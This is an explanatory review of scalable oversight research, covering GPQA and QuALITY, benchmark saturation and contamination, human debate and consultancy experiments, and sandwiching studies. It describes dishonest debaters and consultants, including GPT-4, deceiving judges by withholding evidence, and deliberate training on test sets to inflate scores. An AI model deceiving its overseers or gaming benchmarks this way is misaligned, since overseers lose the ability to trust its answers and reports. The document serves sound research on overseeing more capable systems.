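A score of 65% looks low for specialists answering questions in their own field, and it raises the question of how well anybody knows the answers. When a specialist disagrees with the writer, either the question is faulty or the specialist has slipped. Rein and colleagues read through all the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the specialist said, or made clear, that the mistake was their own. Counting those as agreement gives

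$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.74$$

so up to 26% of the questions could be faulty. One definitely was. It concerned Kraus operators, which describe what noise does to a quantum state, and its writer had attributed them to the state instead of to the noise. The third specialist pointed this out, but the team had allowed for only one round of revision, which was already over. A physicist who later wrote to the team could still pick the intended answer, because only one of the options satisfied the necessary conditions.

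The team selected a cleaner subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, which nearly everyone now uses. Most outsiders got each of these questions wrong, while either both checking specialists got it right or one did and the other made an obvious slip. Some of the questions are probably faulty too, since a specialist can choose the intended answer for the wrong reason, but the team guessed that this was rare. More thorough checking would have been expensive. The set had already cost about $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary, because specialists earned close to $100 an hour.

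### Missing information and missing skill

A judge in a QuALITY experiment lacks information that the debaters can supply. Michael and colleagues pointed out that a debate without a time limit could reveal the whole story and remove the gap. They therefore capped quotations at an average of 1.8% of the story per round and took points off the judge for each extra round. They called the remaining gap "a limited notion of expertise gap".

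GPQA's outsiders could already look up almost any fact they wanted, but they lacked the training to know which facts mattered and how to combine them. Quoting a textbook cannot supply that training. Their situation is much closer to the one scalable oversight addresses, where a person can check a more capable system's individual statements but cannot follow how they fit together. It is also closer to the conditions in which OpenAI's debaters found arguments with errors that neither side could locate. In a debate about a short story, by contrast, an honest debater who suspects a false claim can usually check the text.

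Hiding a text has practical advantages, though. Anyone can become an expert on a story within an hour by reading it, so Michael and colleagues could recruit undergraduates from NYU's debating team. An all-human debate on GPQA would need two specialists in the same field, and one of them would have to argue for an answer they know is wrong. Hiding the text also leaves little doubt about what the judge knows, whereas non-expert judges on GPQA may differ in how much university chemistry they remember, if any.

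The two kinds of gap overlap. *GPQA Is Not a Reasoning Benchmark*, an opinion piece in From the New World, objects to calling GPQA a test of reasoning, because the outsiders' failure shows only that the questions require knowledge that is hard to find with a search engine. If so, GPQA's gap is also partly a gap in information, of a kind that takes years to acquire. This is a fair complaint about how people advertise GPQA, but it matters less for oversight, where the important thing is that the judge cannot get the answer alone.

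### How GPQA became a leaderboard

Diamond was convenient for ranking models because it had only 198 questions, all text and multiple choice, so a computer could mark them, and GPT-4 got most of them wrong. Several projects have used it without a judge or an outsider. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, runs most models on it 16 times and compares the results with developers' own scores. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch measured 55%, which Epoch attributed to differences in test settings. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists GPQA as a component of two composite indices of model ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses Diamond to chart how the best attainable score rises with the computing power used in training.

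Models now answer nearly all of Diamond correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, includes a table in which Astra scores 96.0% on Diamond and the weakest of the six models listed scores 92.6%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which reports independent tests, gives Astra 96.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 96.4% in an October run by Epoch. One percentage point on Diamond is two questions, so the leaders each miss seven or eight questions and their scores differ by less than one question.

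Some of those last few questions may have no right answer. According to LabIndex, Epoch estimates that 5% to 10% of Diamond's questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at around 95%. This estimate is second-hand, but it fits a point the GPQA team made when scores were much lower. They said that once a model's score exceeds the share of valid questions, further gains come mostly from predicting the question writers' mistakes.

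Artificial Analysis compares these scores with an expert accuracy of 65%, which is about thirty points lower. The comparison is unfair to the experts because their 65% comes from the full collection, before the team filtered it. The team chose Diamond's questions partly because experts had answered them correctly.

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to separate good models from better ones. For the same reason, Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard.

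QuALITY is missing from both OpenAI's table and Artificial Analysis' list of tests, which use much longer documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for nearly two hundred QuALITY texts. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Current models would very probably come close to human accuracy on QuALITY, but the 2021 baselines cannot show that.

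### When the answers leak into training data

Both sets are public, so their questions can end up in models' training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this happened by accident. On Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, GPQA is labelled "train", the default for a set with only one part. The developers' software selected data by label, so paraphrased GPQA questions entered the training material in English and German. The model's Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during training, but it didn't jump when the questions were introduced, and scores on some other tests rose at least as much. Outsiders noticed the problem only because the developers had published their training data, which few leading companies do. The developers withdrew the scores.

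Deliberate contamination can raise scores substantially. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six test sets. It beat the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples by an average of 10.8 points, and on Diamond it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test contamination generally worsened sharply within a month. None of these cases concerns a leading model's GPQA score, and those scores may well be genuine. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when a test is both old and exposed, the useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. Diamond has at most seven or eight such questions, and some of them may be faulty.

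In oversight research, a debater is supposed to know the answer, so a model that gets 96% of Diamond right is a far better stand-in for an expert than GPT-4 was. Finding a judge is difficult. A model judge has to be clearly weaker than the debaters, which rules out all six models in OpenAI's table. A human outsider knows as little organic chemistry as in 2023, but can now ask a chatbot that knows the subject, so experimenters have to forbid chatbot use. Sandwiching is harder still, since it is doubtful that many experts can beat these models on Diamond.

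Leaked answers also weaken the experiment, because a judge that has memorised them does not need the debate. If a debater has memorised them, it can pick the option to defend but may be unable to explain why that option is correct, so its arguments are no longer those of an expert.

QuALITY preserves the expertise gap better as models get stronger, because the experimenter creates the gap by withholding the story from the judge, and better reading ability doesn't close it. Its weakness is that the stories are free online. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably trained on them, which did not matter for a debater that received the story anyway, but they warned that a model acting as judge might remember the plot. New, unpublished stories would solve this at modest cost.

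Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used neither set. After finding most available tests saturated or unreliably marked, they chose programming problems and abstract visual puzzles that a computer can check. Their judges see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the gap is purely in skill. Researchers can measure it in advance by having the judge and the stronger model each attempt the tasks alone. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge solved 12.5%.

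## Debates between people

Researchers at NYU ran three experiments, two published in 2022 and one in 2023, in which people argued over QuALITY questions before human judges. In the first two, the arguments did not help judges find the right answer. In the third, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert. OpenAI's team had wanted to make this comparison but dropped it. The three studies share a question set and one author, Bowman, but they differ in so many other ways that the later result does not simply overturn the earlier ones.

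### One argument for each answer

For the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork. Each writer read a whole text and then defended one of two possible answers to each question, the right one about half the time. Writers could use up to 500 characters per argument and supported it with one to three quotes from the text. They earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The researchers did not reveal the right answers until the judges had voted. They released 2,944 arguments on 112 texts.

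The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. All of them could look at the text for 90 seconds. In the first condition, they had only the text. In the second, they also saw the snippets from both writers and could click on a snippet to go to its place in the text. The third condition added the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, for 15 cents plus another 40 if they were right.

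The results depend a little on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had fooled most readers in QuALITY's timed check, some were the ones that careful readers found most tempting, and about half met both criteria.

| Wrong answer had attracted | Text only | Text and snippets | Text, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
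| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by four to ten points, and adding the arguments lowered it by two to five points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

The snippets helped judges even though half came from writers defending a wrong answer. A judge with 90 seconds and a long story mainly needs to know where to look, and both writers pointed to relevant passages. The arguments then told the judge how to interpret those passages, and half of that advice was bad.

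Judges may also have paid the arguments little attention. They typically took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, and three extra seconds is too short to read two full-length arguments. In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, in some cases after finding them too misleading. Those who used the arguments and those who ignored them were about equally accurate. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although right answers did not have longer arguments than wrong ones.

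Running out of time does not seem to explain the result, since most workers answered before the 90 seconds were up. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the problem was how they had collected the arguments. Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing case, so the judge never saw anyone point out an argument's flaws. The proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei includes a second debater to point out those flaws.

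### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, kept the questions and arguments and hired new writers to attack them. (The main text gives the number of writers as ten and the appendix as twelve.)

One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of humans. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters who are after the humans. The debater replying to the wrong answer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The debater replying to the right answer calls it deceptive because it leaves out the masters' bad intentions, and adds that the masters are "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The first study lacked this kind of exchange, and here the honest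 reply seems decisive.

The researchers also chose their judges more carefully. They hired 32 people from 144 applicants and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each decision instead of 90 seconds. They decided twice, once after the opening arguments and once after the replies, and on some questions they saw only the snippets.

Judges answered on a seven-position slider, with the middle position for abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents, a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents, and a fully confident wrong answer cost 60 cents. At those rates, a judge did best to abstain unless at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick a side. The researchers then changed the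 amounts so that a judge did best to abstain unless at least 75% sure.

| Better to abstain below | Judge saw the text and | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

These results are for decisions made after the replies. Under the first scheme, the replies barely changed accuracy, since judges who saw arguments had been right 72.8% of the time before reading the replies. Under the second scheme, their accuracy rose by about four points between the two decisions, but it also rose by more than three points among judges who saw no arguments. When abstentions were excluded, neither the arguments nor the replies nor the payment scheme had a statistically significant effect on how often judges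 were right. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not help with this kind of reading comprehension task, though it might still help with highly technical tasks. Bad writing does not obviously explain the result. Four of the researchers reread a sample and gave both the arguments and the replies average marks above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of replies defending the right answer and 85% of those defending the wrong one answered the opposing argument. But they noticed that the two sides were more evenly matched on questions that ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. They suspected that such questions make it hard to test debate on reading comprehension.

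### The 2023 rules

Michael and colleagues kept the question set but changed nearly everything else. They ran pilots in the autumn of 2022 and collected their data between February and August 2023 from 19 people, all employed by NYU. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Participants both debated and judged, though nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

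A debate goes like this:

1. The judge, who never sees the story, reads the question and the two answers and gives each answer a probability.
2. Two debaters who have the story write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them.
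3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see. The judge then either ends the debate or asks for another round.
4. In each later round, one debater writes and then the other responds. The judge sees both statements only when both are finished, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would give the game away.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities become the verdict. Everyone learns the official answer and fills in a questionnaire about what went right or wrong.

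Several of these rules came from the pilots. When judges had to stay silent, debaters repeated the same points, and nobody cleared up the judges' basic misunderstandings. Honest debaters also agreed to stop too early, because they knew the story and overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who didn't.

The judge's score is

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. Suppose a judge continues twice and finishes 90% sure. If the judge has picked the right answer, the score is $\log_2(0.9) - 0.10 \approx -0.25$. If not, $p$ is only 0.1 and the score is about $-3.42$. A judge who declares the question a toss-up at the start and leaves scores $-1$.

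This formula penalizes exaggeration. Before the deduction for length, a judge who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of $-0.88$, while the same judge claiming to be 95% sure can expect $-1.35$. The penalty for another round is small. It deducts 0.05 points, while going from a well-founded 90% to a well-founded 92% raises the expected score by about 0.07. Debaters received $\log_2$ of the probability that the judge gave their own answer, with no deduction for length, so someone who expected to lose had no reason to make a worse argument just to finish sooner. The scores were used for leaderboards and did not affect pay, which was hourly.

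### One expert instead of two

In consultancy, the judge questions one expert, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge sees the same two answers as in a debate and can continue for as many rounds. The consultant can write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge can receive the same amount of text in both formats.

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person evaluates the output of a system that knows more and may be wrong. Consultants in the experiment argue for the correct answer half the time. A real system would probably be right more often, but the even split gives consultancy and debate the same baseline, since a judge would get half the questions right either by always believing the consultant or by picking a debater at random.

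The paper includes transcripts of one question in all the formats. The question asks why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. A good quotation supports it, because he tells the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

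The judge at first leaned 70% towards the wrong answer, having failed to notice that the honest debater's quotation mentioned weapons. The judge then asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he stole from the Cubans in a stolen car. The opponent had no answer to this, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

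In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer. Over eleven rounds, the judge asked what evidence might support the other side and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant cooperated cheerfully and mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested, but never quoted the line about the planted invoice. The judge ended up 60% sure of the wrong answer and suspected that the consultant was hiding something. Michael and colleagues selected this pair because debate worked and consultancy did not, so it illustrates how a consultant can win but not how often that happens.

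### What happened in the 413 sessions

The researchers ran both formats with people arguing and again with GPT-4 arguing. The judges were people throughout.

| Format | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, people arguing | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy, people arguing | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate, GPT-4 arguing | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
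| Consultancy, GPT-4 arguing | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Debate between people was more accurate and quicker than consultancy, with transcripts about two thirds as long. The difference in the number of rounds is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), so the evidence for speed is stronger than the evidence for accuracy. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%, so the judges who saw more of the text did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to support their claims with quotations because their word alone carries little weight, while a debater's claim gains credibility if an equally well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

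Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. A judge who learned nothing would be wrong half the time, but a dishonest consultant can't keep a judge at that rate by staying quiet, because a judge who knows that half of all consultants are lying will hold evasion against them. The group discussed cases like this in regular feedback sessions. Consultants learned that looking helpful can work in their favor when a judge asks for evidence on the other side. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or to put the opposite version of the story to the consultant and see how the consultant responded.

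The average scores look worse than the accuracies. In three of the four formats, the average judge would have scored higher by declaring a toss-up at the start. Length accounts for most of the shortfall in human consultancy, but overconfidence also contributes. Before the charge for length, a judge who is right 74% of the time and always claims to be 74% sure scores $-0.83$ on average, while these judges averaged about $-1$.

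The calibration error measures both this overconfidence and underconfidence. The researchers grouped verdicts into ten-point bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. In human debates, the average gap was 11 points. Judges in those debates tended to be underconfident when they stated less than 90% confidence and overconfident when they stated more. When they claimed to be at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for anyone hoping to act only on verdicts that judges are sure about.

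### Why judges went wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in the wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One session can have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause | Debates (24) | Consultancies (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |
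| Honest side did not use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| A debater did not respond to the other | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty question or official answer | 3 | 1 |

Thirteen cases of withheld evidence are enough to account for debate's whole advantage. If the judges in those cases had found the right answer, consultancy would have had 12 errors in 96 sessions (12.5%), against an error rate of 15.6% for debate. The researchers labeled the cases themselves and knew which format they were reading, so the exact number should be treated with some caution. Still, the pattern fits the idea that an opponent helps mainly by bringing up evidence that a liar leaves out. Honest debaters did not always do this, and they left important evidence unused in 11 of the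 24 debates they lost.

Michael and colleagues argue that errors in debate should be easier to fix. Six judges stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other, and two more stopped immediately after changing their minds. It would be simple to require one more round in these situations. If that had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have been about 90%, close to the 92.5% that the researchers consider possible given the faults in the questions. They think the scoring rule failed to prevent early stopping because it didn't account for the time and effort of judging another round.

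Bowman was less hopeful in the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He noted that the project had taken many months of intensive work and said there might not be much "low-hanging fruit" left on QuALITY. The two views are hard to reconcile without trying the extra rule. The rule might help less than the error counts suggest, because a further round also gives the dishonest debater another chance.

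Debates about short stories were not significantly affected by the kind of argument that had defeated OpenAI's debate team, in which neither side can locate the error. Ordinary mistakes caused more trouble. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one decided that a deliberate lie would help the correct side win. The instructions did not tell judges to punish lies, but judges usually voted against a debater they had caught in an obvious one.

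### How solid is the ten-point difference?

Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference between human debate and human consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about one time in 25. Judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, and the standard test for comparing two proportions gives p = 0.043 for these counts. A common correction for whole-number counts raises this to 0.063. Without the correction, one more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised it to 0.059, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

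The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage over consultancy runs from almost zero to about 21 points, with ten points in the middle. Debate might therefore be much better than consultancy or hardly better at all. Some readers later accused the paper of overselling its result.

These calculations treat the sessions as independent, which isn't quite true. The researchers used several questions from each story and sometimes held more than one session on the same question, so the 250 sessions provide less information than 250 unrelated ones would. If some stories were easier than others, verdicts within a story would be more alike, so the researchers compared how much verdicts varied within a story with how much they varied overall. They found little sign of this effect, but with an average of two or three sessions per story, they could have detected it only if it were strong.

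The mix of judges is a more serious worry, because some judges were much better than others. Two of them got all 36 of their human debates right, while the rest were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. Comparing that 80% with the consultancy results of all the judges would be unfair to debate, because it leaves out the best judges on one side only. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that gives each judge an individual level of skill. In the model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies, and the difference remains barely significant (p = 0.0487). However, the model does not account for who was arguing, and the pool of debaters also changed over the months.

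The timing of the sessions could also have skewed the result in either direction. Debates began in February, but the team did not develop the consultancy format until June. By then the judges had months of practice at questioning people about stories, which should have helped them with consultants. But they had no practice at questioning a lone expert, and the dishonest consultants were skilled debaters. Randomly assigning sessions to formats from the start would have removed the problem. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the design grew as they went along, and blame limits on engineering, people's availability and their own foresight.

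The choice of baseline matters as much as the statistics, because consultancy makes a single expert look worse than many real ones would be. A judge who always believed an expert who was right nine times out of ten would beat the 84% accuracy that judges reached with debates. Consultancy does, however, represent the case that scalable oversight is about, where the judge has no such track record to rely on.

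### From two skill levels to a trend

GPT-4 argued worse than the students did. When students replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues read this as evidence that debate works better, and consultancy worse, as the arguers become more skilled. If so, debate would become more useful as AI systems become harder to supervise.

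Neither change is statistically significant. The test that gives a p-value of 0.043 for the main comparison gives about 0.22 for the rise in debate and 0.33 for the fall in consultancy. Testing directly whether debate's advantage is larger with people than with GPT-4 gives about 0.13. The pattern is suggestive, but with this much noise, four percentages will often form a pattern by chance.

GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than skill. It quoted less than half as much, and about a third of its quotations in debates repeated earlier ones. It rarely engaged with its opponent. Judges did better when GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer (87% right) than when it was defending a right one (74%). OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it lied badly. Judges found that asking for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, often exposed the lie. When GPT-4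 was telling the truth, judges had no lie to catch and so never reached a point where they could stop doubting. Michael and colleagues allow that the high accuracy in GPT-4's consultancies may therefore reflect its training in honesty rather than a lack of argumentative skill.

Two data points can't establish a trend. Researchers would need debaters at several skill levels arguing under the same rules, which is much easier to arrange with models than with students. Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may not have discovered every dishonest strategy. The students had a few months and the chance of a place on a leaderboard, while training could push an AI system much harder to find winning strategies.

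### Why the third experiment came out differently

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why they found an advantage when the two earlier studies had not. Their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. All three reasons are plausible, but none of the three studies tested any of these differences by changing it alone.

The argument about length concerns incentives. In the 2022 studies, the last debater to write knew that nobody would answer. In 2023 the judge could always ask for another round, so any lie could be challenged. The two-turn study found no effect from adding a single reply, but nobody could answer that reply either. Human debates in 2023 averaged only 2.7 rounds, so if length made the difference, the threat of further rounds probably mattered more than the rounds themselves. An experiment could test this by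 telling half of the debaters in advance when the debate will end.

The only direct evidence on the effect of judges' questions comes from the 2022 pilots. The researchers' impression was that debates with silent judges were confusing and often ended too soon, but they gave no accuracy figures. In the debate about Pashkov, a question helped because the judge's request for an explanation drew out the decisive line. Questions also help in consultancy, where the judge can interrogate the consultant, so allowing them does not obviously favour either format.

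Hiding the story seems the most important of the three. In the 2022 studies, a judge who distrusted both writers could check the text, and judges with only the text and the snippets were right about three quarters of the time. That leaves less room for arguments to help. The researchers came close to testing this twice. Changing the time limit in the single-turn pilots made little difference, but even the shortest limit let judges search the text. In the pilot for the two-turn study, 32 judges gave their first answers without seeing the text, but the paper reports how long they took and not how often they were right.

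Michael and colleagues also used competitive debaters instead of freelance writers, and replaced online workers with judges who trained together for months and discussed their mistakes. They also made the question set harder by leaving out questions that a sentence or two could settle. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference.

The largest change was in what the researchers compared debate with. Both 2022 studies gave the comparison group the quotations that the two sides had chosen, to test whether arguments added anything. They found that the quotations helped judges but the arguments did not. The 2023 study tested whether two experts are better than one, and found that debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single expert. These results could both be explained if judges mostly need evidence picked by both sides. The quotations alone would provide that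 in 2022, whereas a dishonest consultant in 2023 would supply evidence from one side only. Missing evidence was in fact the typical failure in consultancy.

This explanation is simpler than the three reasons in the paper, but may be too simple. Judges in the 2023 debates could not look up the context of a quotation, so they depended on the debaters to explain how the quotations fitted together. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater helped decide the outcome by pointing out that the planted invoice came later in the story than the sale. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the study's researchers still took the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models can argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain. An experimenter could test how much the arguments contributed by hiding the story and showing some judges only the quotations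 from both sides. The pilot for the two-turn study did this for some of its judgements, but the paper does not report their accuracy.

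## People answering questions with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment at Anthropic in 2022 to see whether non-experts could get expert-quality answers from a model. People who could chat with an unreliable model answered about three quarters of a set of hard questions correctly. The model alone scored roughly ten percentage points lower, and people alone scored 18 to 28 points lower. Later experiments with other models have been less encouraging.

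### Two loops and two simplifications

A full sandwiching study has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep questioning or retraining the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts join only after that, to compare the result with the model's performance under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method and start again until they can say whether any method of that kind works and, if none does, how often and how badly such methods fail.

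The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because people supervising a system that outperforms every expert would have nobody to tell them they had stopped too early.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it or look inside it, and the questions came with answer keys, so no experts took part. The researchers thought success with a fixed model would be nearly as informative as success in the full design, because correct answers obtained this way could later be used as training data. The answer keys were a bigger compromise, because they let the researchers score answers but not learn how well the same model would have done with experts supervising it.

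### Questions, time limits and scores

One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from practice exams ranging from high school to professional qualification level. The other used QuALITY, whose texts take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants at most five minutes per question. Participants could search the text, and the model had the full text. The model was an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful.

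Surge AI, a company that supplies data workers, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, and said how confident they were in each answer. They could restart the conversation at any time, which was useful because after the model made a mistake, its later replies tended to be consistent with that mistake.

One question was about how a night in a pleasure palace had hurt a space captain called Dennis, apart from the money he spent. The participant asked for a quotation. The model replied that Dennis's absence had let a pirate escape, but supported this with a passage about him reading a letter. The participant then asked about details from the other answer options. When asked whether anyone had mugged Dennis, the model answered yes and described a space battle with no mugging in it. It also answered that he had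 lost his fiancée and had never been in rehab. The participant used these partly wrong replies to work out the right answer, which was that Dennis missed a call to duty, his employer disciplined him and his girlfriend left.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, answers combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
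| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a reward model chose which version to use. On MMLU, this method only matched the combined answers of four unaided people, so the model was barely more capable than the people it was supposed to surpass.

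### Eight people, after two exclusions

The table covers four people per task because Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group. Working alone, these two had scored far higher than the others, with 84% against 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

There is a good argument for dropping these two people, since someone who beats the model is not a non-expert. But removing the best unaided scorer on each task also lowers the unaided average, which would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY with all five people included. The paper does not give the two people's scores with the model, so readers can't calculate the gain for the full group. The finding that assisted people beat the model alone is probably more reliable, because people this good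 are unlikely to have lowered the assisted average. Still, each of them working alone scored higher than the combined answers of four people who had the model's help.

The samples of questions were small too. With 100 questions, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The model's scores come from the full question sets, so an easier batch of questions could explain part of a ten-point lead over the model, but hardly the 28 points that individuals gained on QuALITY.

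### When the group was certain

With the model, people's average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% and their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, their average confidence with the model (75%) was close to their accuracy (77%).

Combining the answers made calibration worse on both tasks. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave each option. If the products are scaled to add up to one, four people who are each 60% sure of the same answer become more than 99% sure as a group. That much confidence would be reasonable if they had formed their opinions independently, but all four had been talking to the same model. The group reached maximum confidence on 84 MMLU questions and got 16 of them wrong, which was most of its 22 errors.

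A careful participant could still go wrong, as one did on an MMLU question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer is authoritarian. The participant used a method that others had found helpful, restarting the model and entering the options as separate true-or-false questions. The model labelled both "laissez-faire" and "authoritarian" false, and the participant chose "democratic". The one clue to the mistake was that the model had first ranked democratic leadership as the most productive but later ranked "participative" leadership above it.

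### Help or oversight?

These scores show that the model was useful, but people can benefit from a model without being able to tell when it is wrong. The experiment also made the model's errors easier to spot than they would be for real overseers, who would have no answer key. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. The feedback seems to have taught them little, though, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

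People can also answer some questions that models get wrong, and vice versa. On MMLU, people working alone and the model asked directly each answered 57% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 82% of questions. A person who answered the familiar questions and accepted the model's answers to the rest could therefore do much better than either alone, even without noticing any of the model's false statements.

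Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found some evidence that this had happened. In the Anthropic data, people were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. MMLU conversations averaged almost eleven turns, so most participants presumably did more than ask once and agree. But if much of the gain comes from combining people's knowledge with the model's, it should shrink as models' knowledge comes to include everything their users know.

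QuALITY is a better case for oversight because participants checked the model's claims against the story. They asked for quotations and searched the text for them, or looked up a distinctive phrase the model had used, such as "radium gun". This method works only when there is a source to search.

### Replacing the person with a weaker model

Experiments with human participants usually take several weeks to set up. In 2022 Bowman considered replacing the human non-expert with a weaker language model, an approach he called artificial sandwiching. Researchers could then test a new oversight method in a few hours. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a whole book.

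The model standing in for the supervisor has to be too weak to do the task alone but good enough to make a serious attempt at supervising. Bowman saw a harder problem in the relationship between the two models. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by handing over the task and accepting the stronger one's answer, which leaves nothing to oversee. The stronger model must therefore sometimes work against the weaker one. Debate includes this conflict because one debater has to defend a wrong answer, but researchers using other methods would have to add it themselves. One reader suggested a chess assistant that occasionally recommends a subtly losing move. Bowman wasn't sure that coping with such an assistant would differ from learning from any other noisy data.

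Artificial sandwiching also gives researchers no practice working with people and does not show them the particular ways people and models misunderstand each other. Bowman continued to prioritize human experiments and wanted to use models to pilot them.

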